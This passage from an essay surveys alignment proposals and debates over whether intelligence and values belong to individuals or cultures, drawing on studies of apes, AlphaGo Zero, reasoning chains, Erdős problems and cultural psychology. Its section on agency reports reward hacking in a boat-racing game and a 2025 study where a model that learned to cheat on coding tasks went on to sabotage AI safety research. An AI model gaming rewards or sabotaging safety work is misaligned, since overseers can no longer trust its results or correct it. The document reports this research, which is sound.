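Levine and colleagues suggest comparing possible agreements by multiplying each person's gain relative to having no agreement. Suppose one rota gives Anna a gain of 8 and Ben a gain of 1, while another gives each of them 4. The first has the larger total (9 against 8), but the second ranks higher because its product is larger (16 against 8). This measure is called the Nash product, after the mathematician John Nash, and it disfavours agreements that leave someone with almost no gain.

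The system then subtracts a penalty for the effort its method takes. Suppose the ward's usual rule produces a rota with a product of 12 and has a penalty of 1, while a simulated negotiation would produce a rota with a product of 16 but has a penalty of 6. The rule scores 11 and the simulation 10, so the rule is the better choice. In an unusual case where the rule's product was only 4, the rule would score 3 and the simulation, still at 10, would be better.

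This calculation has a problem because including costs makes the system's choice depend on the scale it uses for each person's gains. Without costs, doubling all of Anna's numbers would double every product and leave the best rota the same. With costs included, doubling her numbers in the first example would give the rule a score of 23 and the simulation 26, so the system would choose the simulation although nothing about either nurse had changed. Someone would have to decide how Anna's gains compare with Ben's, which is the kind of comparison many people turn to bargaining to avoid. Levine and colleagues present the formula as only one way to make their proposal precise.

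The formula can also reproduce inequality. Suppose two firms can share $10 million if they cooperate, but without a deal one would have $6 million and the other nothing. If the firms care only about money, the formula gives the richer firm $8 million and the poorer one $2 million. Whether this is fair depends on how the richer firm got its advantage, so Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say a bargain may need a fair starting position.

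Levine and colleagues report that, in an experiment with language models, a simple prompt can encourage a model to choose between rules and simulated bargaining in a way that balances effort against accuracy. This is evidence that a model can follow the method, but it doesn't settle whether a simulated agreement has any authority over people who never made it. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued that a hypothetical contract isn't a contract at all. A designer can reply that the simulation is only a way to find a fair decision, but then the decision's fairness justifies it, rather than the simulated agreement.

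### Thick models of value

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that aligning AI systems with their users or operators isn't enough, because companies and markets can distort what people value. For example, someone joins a social network because she wants meaningful connection. The recommendation program records this as engagement, the company reports it as daily active users, and investors see quarterly revenue. The program could do exactly what the company wants and still keep her scrolling when she would rather see her friends. Edelman and colleagues therefore want to align institutions and AI systems at the same time.

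They think this requires a better way to represent values. Lists of preferences don't record why people want things, so an addiction can look the same as a commitment. Written principles such as "be helpful" don't have enough structure to guide a system in new cases. If a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, a helpful chatbot might supply them, refuse, or explain the ideas behind the questions. A thick model of value restricts what counts as a value and records how values support one another, without specifying which values people should have. For example, it might exclude "getting rich" because people want money for the sake of other things.

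Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman, who also contributed to *Full-Stack Alignment*, tested one such model in 2024 with about 500 Americans.

1. A chatbot asked participants how ChatGPT should respond in difficult cases, such as that of a Christian girl considering an abortion.
2. It then asked them what they would pay attention to when choosing a response. Some participants who had wanted to tell the girl that the Bible forbids abortion ended up looking for ways to help her to consult mentors with more experience of life.
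3. Participants judged whether somebody who moved from one such value to another would become wiser in that situation.
4. The researchers combined these judgements into a map, called a moral graph, and used it to find the values that participants considered wisest.

Edelman and colleagues report that 89% of participants thought the process and its result were fair, even if their own value didn't win. That is high for such a divisive subject, though the figure comes from the method's designers. It measures whether people accepted the process and doesn't show how a chatbot trained on the result would behave.

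Edelman and colleagues warn that when people develop their values in conversation with an AI system, it becomes hard to distinguish what they think from what the system suggested, yet their own method relies on an interview of this kind. A participant who sincerely believes that abortion is murder might say that the interview replaced her conviction with something milder. The designers decided in advance that slogans aren't values, which may have made agreement easier to reach.

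Edelman and colleagues have proposals for institutions but few examples. In one proposal, an AI intermediary would bargain on behalf of thousands of customers and pay a company according to how much its product improved the customers' lives by their own standards. Edelman and colleagues describe the whole approach as "still mostly theoretical".

### Duties that depend on the setting

In *Decolonial AI Alignment* (2024), Kush Varshney of IBM objects to companies building one moral outlook into a closed model and expecting everyone else to accept it. He compares this to colonial powers replacing the values of the people they ruled. His alternative draws on Hinduism, which he describes as a tradition of argument without a single founder, book or dogma, and on its idea of *viśeṣa-dharma*, or notions of right and wrong specific to a context. An AI system would then be aligned with the duties that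 apply where people use it.

Communities could teach a model these duties if its developer let them modify it. Fully retraining a large model is expensive, but low-rank adaptation makes smaller changes cheaper. One part of a model might be a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, or about 16.8 million. The method leaves this grid unchanged and adds a correction calculated from two thin grids. If each thin grid has 4,096 by 8 numbers, a community has to train only about 65,500 numbers, or 0.4% of the number in the original grid.

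Varshney cites UlizaLlama as an example of what open models allow. Jacaranda Health made it for East African users by further training Meta's Llama 2 on 322 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of Kiswahili, then training it to answer questions about health, farming and other local subjects. This shows that a local organisation can adapt a model's language and knowledge. It is weaker evidence that a community can give a model different moral duties, because these are harder to collect as data and the community's members may disagree about them.

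A health service could face such a dispute early on. A pregnant teenager and the elders of her village might want different answers about contraception, and "the community's values" doesn't specify whose answer the model should give. Hindu texts have also assigned duties by caste and sex. B. R. Ambedkar, who later chaired the committee that drafted India's constitution, attacked the religious basis of caste in *Annihilation of Caste* (1936). Varshney can reply that the tradition he admires has room for heretics, but developers who wanted to follow it would then have to record the heretics' views along with the majority's.

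### Whether thinking of AI as an agent makes it cheat

All these proposals change what an AI system aims at, but most still treat it as an agent with aims. The preprint *From Agents to Relations* goes further, claiming that this way of thinking causes the failures alignment researchers are trying to prevent, including deception and reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score without doing what its designers wanted. It describes alignment as a condition that people, institutions and AI systems maintain between them, so nobody can install it in a machine.

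In 2016, researchers at OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets repeatedly, and it never finished the race. Its training strengthened whatever behaviour raised the score, and would have done so whatever the researchers believed about agents.

People's relationships don't prevent this kind of failure either. Teachers have close ties with their pupils, but some still teach to the test when officials reward test scores. In both cases, the failure comes from strong pressure to raise a flawed measure. If "treating AI as an agent with an objective" means applying that pressure, the preprint is right, but Russell and many other critics of the standard model already agree. If it means using a particular concept of what AI is, the claim needs an explanation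 of how that concept leads to the behaviour.

*From Agents to Relations* recommends five practices that have sustained trust between unequal parties: covenant, congregation, confession, sacrament and faith. It acknowledges that each has characteristic ways of failing. Such a practice could remove reward hacking only if it changed what training rewards, or how quickly people notice and correct a bad score. A congregation of users who watched a system over many years might catch faults that a single test would miss. But if their approval determined its training, the system could learn to flatter them.

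Confession is easier to implement. In 2025 researchers at OpenAI trained a model to report, after each answer, whether it had obeyed its instructions. They rewarded the report only for honesty, so admitting a fault didn't lower the answer's score. This can make cheating easier to detect. But the model is still trained on an objective for its answers, with a second objective added for its reports.

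The best evidence that concepts matter is a 2025 experiment by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic. A model that learned to cheat on programming tasks also began to behave badly elsewhere, for example by sabotaging AI safety research. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it still cheated but behaved badly elsewhere much less. So the way developers describe a situation to a model can affect what it learns from being rewarded. Stopping the cheating itself would have required changing the tasks or the scoring.

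Timaite and Castelle (2025), in *Agents Without Agency*, suggest that companies may benefit from persuading the public that their models are agents, because blame can then shift from the company to the model. That would be a reason to avoid calling AI systems agents even if the label had no effect on how they behaved.

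## Does intelligence come from individual minds or from culture?

Individualists, relational thinkers and collectivists can all agree that a surgeon learned nearly everything she knows from other people, but they disagree about what follows from this. An individualist holds that other people only caused her skill, so she would keep it if all her teachers died. On the constitutive view, other people are part of what makes up the skill, so the ability to operate belongs partly to her team or her profession.

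How much a person's knowledge depends on others is a separate question from how it depends on them. She could have learned 99% of what she knows from others and still carry all of it in her own head. Two bank clerks who had taught each other nothing might be able to open a safe only together, because each knows half the combination. Constantly relying on something also doesn't make it part of one's ability, as Adams and Aizawa objected in the case of Otto's notebook.

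### Toddlers and apes

One way to find out which abilities people get from culture is to test children who have had little time to absorb it. In 2007 Esther Herrmann, Michael Tomasello and colleagues gave the same tests to 105 children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. Ten tasks concerned the physical world, such as keeping track of a reward under a moving cup or using a stick to reach food. Six concerned the social world, such as following someone's gaze or copying a way of getting food out of a tube.

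Children and chimpanzees both got about 68% of the physical tasks right, and orangutans 59%. On the social tasks, the children got 74% right and the apes only about a third. If humans simply had more general intelligence than apes, the children should have outperformed the chimpanzees on the physical tasks too. Herrmann and Tomasello's team concluded that humans have evolved a special talent for learning from others, which children then use to acquire most of their other abilities. They called this the cultural intelligence hypothesis.

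The comparison may exaggerate the social gap. Frans de Waal and colleagues objected in 2008 that the children dealt with their own species and had a parent nearby, while the apes dealt with a human. Later research also suggests that chimpanzees have more social understanding. According to *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition*, they look towards where someone wrongly believes an object is, and they direct warnings at group members who don't know about a danger. The tie on the physical tasks is also uncertain. *A cross-cultural investigation of young children's spontaneous invention of tool use behaviours* notes that children do better than chimpanzees in some studies, and that researchers have rarely tested children outside Western industrial societies.

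Even taken at face value, the result is about what a child brings to culture. A talent for learning from others belongs to the individual child, so an individualist can readily accept the result.

The same is true of a test of the hypothesis on orangutans. Forss, Willems and colleagues (2016), in *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species*, compared Sumatran orangutans, which are sociable in the wild, with the more solitary Bornean species. All the animals lived in zoos under similar conditions. The Sumatrans were better at solving problems and explored more cautiously. Forss and colleagues suggest that when a species has many chances to learn from others, evolution also improves its members' ability to learn alone. If so, each Sumatran orangutan is cleverer on its own because its ancestors had more chances to learn from others, which is a causal debt. But the study compared only two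 species, so some other difference between them could explain the result.

### Tools that nobody invented alone

Tomasello uses the term "cumulative cultural evolution" for the process by which each generation modifies what it inherits, so that languages, tools and institutions build up over time. *The SocialAI school* reports that he credits this process with humanity's most impressive achievements. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich makes the same case in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), with many stories of clever people who died or nearly died because they lacked local knowledge. In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills ran out of food in the Australian interior. They ate plenty of nardoo, a fern that the local Yandruwandha people ate safely, but they wasted away. They probably hadn't prepared it in the way that removes an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1. Their companion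 John King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in.

Experiments can measure how much people's skills depend on learning from others. In 2014 Michael Muthukrishna, Henrich and colleagues had students learn an image-editing task from the previous "generation" of students and then teach the next. Some could learn from five predecessors and others from only one. By the tenth generation, the least skilled student with five teachers did better than the most skilled student with one.

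Culture might even produce things that none of its members understands. Maxime Derex and colleagues tested this in 2019 with a wheel that rolled down a track.

1. A participant had five tries at making the wheel faster by moving weights along its spokes.
2. The next participant saw the last two of these arrangements and how fast they had been, and then had five tries of her own.
3. After five participants, the wheels were faster. But the later participants were no better than the first at predicting which of two wheels would win.

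François Osiurak and colleagues partly repeated the experiment in 2021 and found that participants' understanding did improve along with the wheels. The claim that technology can advance beyond anyone's understanding of it is therefore less well supported than the claim that people do better with more teachers. In either version, the last participant could use the wheel alone. Her predecessors helped make it fast, but nothing in the experiment makes them part of what she can do now.

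### Whether groups differ in intelligence as people do

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, which psychologists attribute to a general factor of intelligence. In 2010 Anita Woolley and colleagues looked for a similar factor in groups. They had 699 people work in groups of two to five on tasks such as solving visual puzzles, brainstorming and dividing up limited resources. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the rest, and a single factor accounted for about 43% of the variation in performance. A group's score on this factor was only weakly related to its members' average or highest individual intelligence, and more closely related to how well they read emotions from photographs of eyes and how evenly they shared the talking.

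Other researchers have disputed almost all of these findings. Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson reanalysed the data from several such studies in 2017 and found little support for a general factor. In the same year, Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta reported three new studies with 312 people. Members' individual IQs explained about 80% of the differences between groups, while taking turns and having more women in the group had no effect. A team led by Christoph Riedl, which included Woolley, replied in 2021 with an analysis of 22 studies and 1,356 groups. They again found the factor and concluded that how members worked together mattered more than how skilled they were.

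Even if Riedl is right, the factor doesn't show that a group is cleverer than its members, because it only compares groups with other groups. A high-scoring group might still do worse than its best member would have done alone. In *Socially-Minded Intelligence*, Bingley, Haslam and Wiles (2024) also point out that a group and its individual members don't always succeed together. For example, a researcher who wants to be first author on highly cited papers may do better in a fragmented laboratory than in a cohesive one that shares the credit evenly.

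Bingley and colleagues also argue that, under Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence, someone who usually solves problems with other people will score too low when tested alone. That seems right, and it is a good reason to test people and AI systems while they work with others, though the score would still belong to the individual.

### A program that learned Go without human games

The individualist's best example among machines is AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind described in 2017. An earlier version of AlphaGo learned from records of human games before it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, but AlphaGo Zero used no human games.

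1. It started by playing against itself, with random moves.
2. Before each move, it explored possible continuations, using a neural network to estimate which moves were promising and who was winning.
3. After the games, training adjusted the network so that it better predicted the moves this search had chosen and the eventual winner.
4. The better network made the next search stronger, and the cycle repeated.

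After three days and 4.9 million games of self-play, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee. For comparison, DeepMind also trained a similar network on human games. That network predicted human moves better, but AlphaGo Zero became the stronger player within a day. The human games came from a tradition thousands of years old, but learning from them gave no lasting advantage over millions of games of self-play.

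DeepMind still gave the program the rules of Go, a way of scoring finished games, and the fact that a position is equivalent to its rotations and reflections. The psychologist Gary Marcus pointed out in 2018 that its designers had also built in the method of searching through moves. In 2019 DeepMind reduced this human input further with MuZero, which learned for itself how a game would unfold, though people still chose the games and told it who had won.

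All of this concerns what caused AlphaGo Zero's skill. Once trained, it could play without anyone's help. It is harder to say how far the case extends beyond Go. A program can teach itself Go because the rules determine who has won every game, which lets it correct its own mistakes. There are no such rules for judging whether a diagnosis was careful or a joke was funny.

By contrast, developers first train large language models to predict text that people have written, which is why Jordan compares such a model to a culture. They later reward the model for correct answers. No experiment like AlphaGo Zero's exists for a general-purpose chatbot, because a program trained without human text would have no information about what English words mean.

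### Arguments inside one chain of thought

A reasoning model writes a long intermediate text, often called a chain of thought, before it answers. Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) claim in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* that these models reason better partly because they simulate a conversation among different perspectives. If so, a single model's reasoning would depend partly on a social process inside it.

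They gave 8,262 problems to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to ordinary chatbots built from the same base models. Another language model then read each chain of thought and counted four conversational behaviours: asking a question and answering it, shifting perspective, disagreeing, and reconciling opposing views. Its counts agreed fairly well with a human rater's. DeepSeek-R1's chains were longer than its counterpart's. After adjusting for length, they were about 35 percentage points more likely to contain a question and answer, and 21 points more likely to contain a shift of perspective.

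The judging model also estimated how many distinct voices each chain contained. *A closer look at the societies of thought paper*, a blog post about the study, gives averages of about 2.9 for the reasoning models and 1.4 for the others, read off one of the study's charts. When DeepSeek-R1 had to rewrite the sentence "I flung my hatred into the burning fire", the judge found seven voices, including one that objected to adding "deep-seated" because the original didn't contain it. To check the method, Kim and colleagues removed the speakers' names from 1,196 human debates. The judge assigned 82% of the words to the right person when there were two speakers, and 69% when there were four.

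They then strengthened the conversation artificially. Inside a smaller version of DeepSeek-R1, they found a pattern of activity that typically accompanied words such as "Oh!" in conversation. They amplified it while the model worked on 1,024 arithmetic puzzles, such as making 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4. Accuracy rose from 27.1% to 54.8%, and all four conversational behaviours became more common.

Two details weaken the conclusion that conversation caused this improvement. Amplifying a randomly chosen conversational pattern helped only about 4 percentage points more than amplifying a random non-conversational one, so most of the 28-point gain came from something specific to this pattern. And when Kim and colleagues suppressed the pattern, the conversation dwindled but accuracy fell only to 23.8%. The pattern may have helped because "Oh!" often comes just before someone notices a mistake. With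 the pattern amplified, the model checked its results against the target nearly six more times per puzzle, which would also help a person working alone.

Training experiments give better evidence. Kim and colleagues rewarded a small model for correct answers and proper formatting, but not for conversation. Its accuracy rose from almost zero to about 58%, and questions and disagreements became more common during training. Other copies were first trained on worked solutions, written as either a dialogue or a monologue. After 40 rounds of reward training, the dialogue group reached 38% and the monologue group 28%. The two groups finished almost level, but with a second small model the dialogue group kept a large lead, at 40% against 18%.

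The dialogues may also have contained more false starts and corrections than the monologues. A fairer test would compare each dialogue with the same text rewritten as a monologue, keeping the mistakes and corrections in the same places. If the dialogue group still learned faster, the change of speaker would explain some of the original difference.

The apparent meaning of a chain of thought can be a poor guide to what it does. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam (2025) trained models from scratch on problems paired with reasoning steps from other problems. These models did about as well as models trained on the correct steps, and better on unfamiliar kinds of problem.

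In *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?*, Herrmann (not the Herrmann who tested the apes), Girrbach and colleagues (2026) looked for eight roles, such as planner and verifier, in the internal activity of four models. Activity linked to these roles helped predict whether an answer would be correct, but randomly chosen patterns of activity predicted it about as well. Strengthening particular roles at particular moments raised three models' scores slightly and cut the fourth's from 53% to 38.5%. These results give little support to the idea of separate characters inside the model, although the study doesn't directly repeat Kim and colleagues' work because its roles are stages of problem-solving.

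Kim and colleagues decline to say whether the text is a discussion among simulated people or one mind simulating a discussion. Agüera y Arcas, a co-author of the study, went further in an earlier essay, arguing that much of intelligence is "inherently dialogic, hence social". The inference from dialogic to social is doubtful, since a novelist working alone can write a quarrel between two sisters.

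For now, "society" looks like a metaphor for the voices in a chain of thought. Members of a real society have different knowledge and goals, and can leave. The voices come from the same network and share the same input text and reward. The word would be more than a metaphor if researchers could remove one voice from the network and find that the others continued to work but still lacked the information found only in that voice.

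### Problems that nobody had solved

A language model that proves a theorem nobody has proved before does more than pass on what people already knew. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports that OpenAI announced in May 2026 that one of its models had disproved a 1946 conjecture by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős about distances between points. But when companies announce their successes without their failures, outsiders can't tell how often the models succeed or how much help they had.

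*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) reports a controlled test of five AI models on 68 open conjectures. Thomas Bloom, who keeps a catalogue of Erdős's problems, chose conjectures he considered especially hard and interesting. Each model had one attempt at every conjecture, with a budget of $300 and no human guidance, and had to write its proofs in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra settled two conjectures, and the other four models settled none. In further attempts with larger budgets, Astra brought its total to five.

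One of the five is about adding numbers in pairs. For the set 1, 2, 3, the sums of the pairs are 3, 4 and 5, and the primes that divide at least one sum are 2, 3 and 5. Erdős and Paul Turán showed in 1934 that, for a set of n numbers, the count of such primes grows at least as fast as the logarithm of n. Erdős later asked for a proof that it grows faster. Astra proved that it grows at least as fast as the square root of n. For a million numbers, ignoring constant factors, this raises the guaranteed count from about 14 to 1,000.

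People had supplied almost everything except these answers. Erdős or his colleagues had asked the questions, and Bloom had chosen them. Astra had learned from human writing, and during the test it could use a library of formal mathematics and an offline collection of 476,000 papers. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) shows how much a proof can rely on earlier work. The model's answer to the 1946 problem took 18 pages because it could cite a deep theorem that others had proved. The Lean version had to prove that theorem from more basic results and took 1.2 million lines.

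Removing some of these supplies would show which ones matter. Adamczewski had already tried this on an easier set of conjectures, and found that models did no better with the collection of papers than without it. They may already have absorbed what they needed from the literature in training. A more demanding test would train a model on everything except graph theory, and then see whether it could still prove the Erdős–Sós conjecture about graphs, one of Astra's five. This would measure how much the proof depends on earlier work, but that dependence would still be causal. A mathematician who proves a theorem alone also uses methods she learned from others, and people still say that she proved it, so they should say the same of Astra.

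But solving a problem is only part of mathematics. Adamczewski and Bloom caution that a new proof may only recombine old ideas, and that experts need time to tell whether it does. Bloom found Astra's disproof of a 1931 conjecture easier to follow after he reworked it in terms of lattices (regular grids of points). Astra's other four proofs still need this kind of work. A collectivist can fairly say that a result becomes part of mathematics only when mathematicians understand it and can build on it, and that no single system can do that for them.

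Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 problems had solutions by 29 October 2026. That count includes solutions by anyone, with or without AI, and many came from a single release of proofs by OpenAI. The count is evidence of rapid progress, but it can't be compared with Astra's score in the controlled test.

### Keeping the people and changing the team

To test whether an ability belongs to a group, researchers have to keep the individuals the same and change only how they are grouped. The psychologists Diane Liang, Richard Moreland and Linda Argote came close to this in the 1990s. They taught people to assemble a radio, either alone or in groups of three, and later had everyone do it in groups of three. Groups that had trained together remembered more of the procedure and made fewer mistakes than groups whose members had trained alone. In a follow-up experiment,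 Moreland and colleagues trained people in groups and then moved them into new ones, and the advantage disappeared.

So the advantage depended on being with those particular partners, not on what each person had learned about radios or about teamwork in general. This is better evidence for a relational view of ability than the studies of apes, wheels or Go. But an individualist can still explain it. Each member had learned who in her group was good at what, and that knowledge was in her own head, though it didn't help her work with strangers.

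A stronger experiment would replace the members of a successful team one at a time until none of the originals remained. If the team kept its advantage, and its new members lost theirs when they moved elsewhere, the ability would seem to belong to the way the team was arranged. Robert Jacobs and Donald Campbell ran a similar experiment in 1961 on a shared mistake. A still point of light seems to move in a dark room, and they planted people in each group who greatly exaggerated the distance. They then replaced the members one by one. Newcomers kept exaggerating for several generations after the last planted member had left, although less and less.

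AI developers could run a cleaner version, because they can copy agents exactly. Suppose a team of agents has worked together for a month and divided up its tasks. Developers could move copies of these agents, with all their memories, into a differently organised team, and put fresh agents into the old team's roles, with access to its shared files. If the copies did well and the fresh agents did poorly, that would favour the individualist account. The opposite result would favour the collectivist one.

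The developers would also need a way to score the result. In *An AI Theory of Mind Can Enhance Our Collective Intelligence*, Harré, Drysdale and Ruiz-Serra (2025) propose measuring how much information a whole system processes, subtracting what its parts process independently, and counting anything above zero as collective intelligence. This test is too easy, because even two lamps can pass it. They could be wired so that both light up if exactly one of them was lit a moment ago, and both go dark otherwise. If they start at random, you can't predict a lamp's future from its own past, but you can predict it perfectly from the pair's past. The pair therefore scores one bit and its parts score zero, though two lamps clearly aren't intelligent. A team of agents should also have to solve problems that its best member can't solve alone with the same information and the same total computing time.

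## Do people hold values singly or together?

A team could solve problems that none of its members could solve alone and still have no values as a team, so evidence about where intelligence resides doesn't settle where values reside. An individualist thinks that someone who knew everything about one nurse's mind could work out everything she values. A relational thinker expects that this person would miss some of her values, because they depend on an understanding between her and other people.

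Some psychologists add that societies differ in how people relate their own wishes to other people's. If so, a program that treats each user as choosing independently might work well in Chicago but misinterpret what people in Chengdu want.

### Independent and interdependent selves

The best-known version of this theory comes from *Culture and the Self*, a 1991 article by the psychologists Hazel Markus and Shinobu Kitayama. They begin with what parents tell a child who won't finish supper. American parents mention starving children elsewhere, so that the child feels lucky to be different. Japanese parents are more likely to mention the farmer, who will feel bad if his rice goes to waste.

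Markus and Kitayama thought that people learn from such exchanges to see themselves in one of two ways. Someone with an independent self sees herself as separate from others, acts on her own goals and feelings, and tries to change her surroundings to suit them. Someone with an interdependent self sees herself as connected to others, pays close attention to what they think and need, and adjusts to them. Suppose two women, one with each kind of self, are offered jobs abroad. The independent one first asks whether she wants to go, and the interdependent one first asks what her leaving would mean for her parents. Markus and Kitayama expected the independent self to be more common in the United States and the interdependent self in East Asia.

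Their theory is about how people picture themselves, not what they are. A man who thinks he is self-made could be wrong. An individualist can accept the theory, because a woman could see herself as inseparable from her family even if that picture were entirely in her own head. The theory still matters for finding out what people value. If a developer asks the second woman what she wants for herself, leaving her parents out of it, she may give a sincere answer that has little to do with how she would decide.

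The evidence for the predicted differences is mixed. A 2002 meta-analysis of many earlier surveys, by Daphna Oyserman, Heather Coon and Markus Kemmelmeier, found that European Americans were, on average, more individualistic and less collectivistic than people elsewhere, as the theory predicts. But they weren't more individualistic than African Americans or Latinos, or less collectivistic than Japanese or Korean people. Among the Asian groups, only the Chinese differed greatly from them on both measures. The Japanese result is a problem for the theory, which took many of its examples from Japan.

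Defenders of the theory can argue that the questionnaires are flawed. Steven Heine and colleagues pointed out, also in 2002, that people rate themselves by comparison with those around them. A Japanese woman who cares a lot about harmony may give herself a middling score because everyone she knows cares about it just as much. Surveys could therefore miss a real difference between countries. This defence is reasonable, but it means supporters need evidence other than self-ratings.

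*Historical Sustenance Style and Social Orientations in China* compares Han Chinese with Mongolians living in China, whose ancestors were mostly herders rather than farmers. The Mongolians were more independent in what they said about themselves and in a symbolic measure of the self's prominence, and they were less likely to give their babies common names. Social orientations also vary within the United States. Earlier research found that collectivist tendencies were strongest in the Deep South and individualist ones in the Mountain West and the Great Plains.

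People also don't seem to be consistently independent or interdependent. In a 2016 study, Vivian Vignoles and colleagues surveyed 55 cultural groups in 33 countries and found seven separate ways in which people can be one or the other. A group might prize self-reliance, for example, without encouraging people to stand out. So a designer who knows only that a user is Japanese knows very little about how she sees herself.

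### Control over AI or connection with it

Ge, Xu and colleagues, including Markus, applied the theory to AI in *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI* (2024). They reasoned that people who see themselves as separate from their surroundings would want to control AI, while people who see themselves as connected to their surroundings would want to connect with it.

The researchers first checked whether their groups differed in the expected way. They showed 131 European Americans, 121 African Americans and 121 Chinese people pictures in which arrows ran between a person and the environment, and asked which picture showed the ideal relationship. On a scale from 1 (the environment strongly influences the person) to 7 (the person strongly influences the environment), the averages were 4.47, 4.20 and 3.62 respectively. The order was as predicted, but all three averages were near the middle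 of the scale.

The main survey included 127 European Americans, 105 African Americans and 116 Chinese people. Each participant read about one imaginary system, such as an AI that manages a home or monitors endangered species, and answered questions about its ideal version. The table gives average ratings on a scale from 1 to 5, followed by the share of each group that chose the more active kind of AI on three of the nine paired options.

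| | European Americans | African Americans | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of controlling the AI | 4.21 | 4.08 | 3.72 |
| Importance of feeling connected to it | 2.61 | 3.13 | 3.81 |
| Ideal AI has feelings and emotions | 24% | 44% | 82% |
| Ideal AI also needs care from people | 17% | 31% | 59% |
| Ideal AI has autonomy | 28% | 48% | 76% |

Group membership accounted for 5% of the variation in answers about control, 17% for connection, and 33% for the nine paired options taken together. The differences look large for what people want AI to be like and small for control, which every group considered important. A tendency to agree with survey questions can't explain this pattern, because it would have raised the Chinese ratings for control as well as connection.

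The evidence for the explanation is weaker than the evidence for the differences. Ge and colleagues didn't ask participants in the main survey how they saw themselves, so we can't tell from the results whether the people with more interdependent selves were the ones who wanted connection. In the picture test, group membership accounted for only 7% of the variation. It would be surprising if such a small difference in how people see themselves produced a difference several times as large in what they want from AI, although the test, a single question about arrows, may be a poor measure of how people see themselves.

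The Chinese participants were also nearly nine years younger on average than the European Americans, and about 70% of them were men, compared with 46% of the European Americans. The differences between the groups' answers remained after Ge and colleagues adjusted for age, gender, income and familiarity with AI. But they acknowledge that other differences between the samples could matter, and that they don't know whether people would behave as they answered.

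In 2025 Dunigan Folk, Chenxi Wu and Heine asked different questions and found a similar contrast. Chinese and Japanese adults were more comfortable than Americans with people forming bonds with chatbots. This supports the finding about connection, but the study didn't repeat the survey by Ge and colleagues or test their explanation.

Even if the figures are accurate, they are a poor guide to building separate Chinese and American versions of a product. A company that gave its Chinese companion robot a need for care would follow 59% of the Chinese participants and ignore the other 41%, much as a pooled reward model favors the majority of its raters.

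### Whether a model changes its values with its language

If people in two societies write differently about themselves, a language model might reproduce the difference. Lu, Song and Zhang (2025), in *Cultural tendencies in generative AI*, gave psychological tests to two models, OpenAI's GPT-4 and Baidu's ERNIE 3.5, in English and in Chinese. They ran each test 100 times in each language. Dolan (2026), in *A simple language switch can make AI models behave significantly differently*, describes several of the tests:

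- The models chose between pairs of circles to represent a person's relationship with relatives or colleagues. They picked pairs with more overlap when the request was in Chinese.
- They read about someone's behaviour and rated how far personality or circumstances had caused it. In Chinese, they put more weight on circumstances.
- They judged an argument that cigarettes are healthy because everything made of plants is healthy. In Chinese, they were more likely to reject it as implausible, and in English to accept that it was logically valid.
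- They recommended slogans for an insurance company. In Chinese, they were likelier to choose one about the customer's family over one about the customer's own peace of mind.

Lu and colleagues describe the effects as medium to large. They could also move the English answers towards the Chinese ones by telling the model that it was an average person born and living in China. They attribute the differences to patterns in the text the model learned from, and don't claim that it has a culture as people do. According to MIT Sloan's *Generative AI’s hidden cultural tendencies* (2025), Zhang is concerned that people in countries such as Singapore and Malaysia who use AI in English may absorb individualistic values without noticing.

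One hundred answers from one model are more like one person's answers to the same question on a hundred occasions than like answers from a hundred people. They show how consistently GPT-4 responds to that question, but not whether it would respond in the same way to a similar question, or whether another model would respond as GPT-4 does.

Sun and Wang (2025), in *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs*, object that Lu and colleagues used only 4 to 12 questions for each task. So they wrote 30 to 60 for each of their four main experiments and tested eight newer models. Overall, the language of the request made almost no difference. Language affected five of the models on one or two tasks and the other three on none.

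This isn't an exact repetition, because Lu and colleagues had not released their questions. Sun and Wang wrote their own, based on the same published scales, and made the models give reasons for their answers, which may have changed those answers. In their test of how models explain behaviour, they also told the models to respond as an "average Chinese person" in both languages. Lu and colleagues had found that such an instruction makes the English answers resemble the Chinese ones, so it could have hidden the effect the test was meant to detect. It remains plausible that the older models changed their answers with the language, but it is much less clear that current models do so in general.

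Naming a country in a request may affect the values shown in generated images more than changing the language does. *Whose Values Are Generated?* (2026) examines the values that six image generators depict. When the request mentioned China instead of the United States, the pictures' average score for power distance (acceptance of unequal power) rose by about 0.3 and their score for individualism fell by about 0.2. Switching from English to Chinese changed no score by more than 0.09. English requests that named no country produced pictures closer to the American ones.

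A text model might likewise adapt to a sentence such as "I am from India". *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) points out that doing this regardless of the language the user writes in would be a kind of sycophancy towards a stated identity. The user may hold views that are unusual in India, and the model may not know the usual ones. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) reports that models' descriptions of different countries' values cluster near the middle of almost every scale and differ markedly from survey results.

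A model's country of origin is no better a guide. In *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms* (2026), a Chinese model and an American one described the state they would ideally be in. Psychologists have found that Americans tend to value excitement more than Chinese people do, yet the Chinese model used far more words for excited feelings than the American one (1.88 per answer versus 0.06). But when the same companies' image generators depicted people succeeding, the American company's images showed more excitement, as expected.

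These conflicts are less surprising given the work of Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*. They tested three assumptions behind the use of surveys to measure a model's cultural values:

- Stability means that the result reflects the model and not the way the researcher set up the survey. Khan and colleagues found that trivial changes in how they presented a question could change the answers substantially.
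- Extrapolability means that if a model agrees with a culture on some issues, it will probably agree with it on others. Agreement on one set of issues turned out to be a poor predictor of agreement on the rest.
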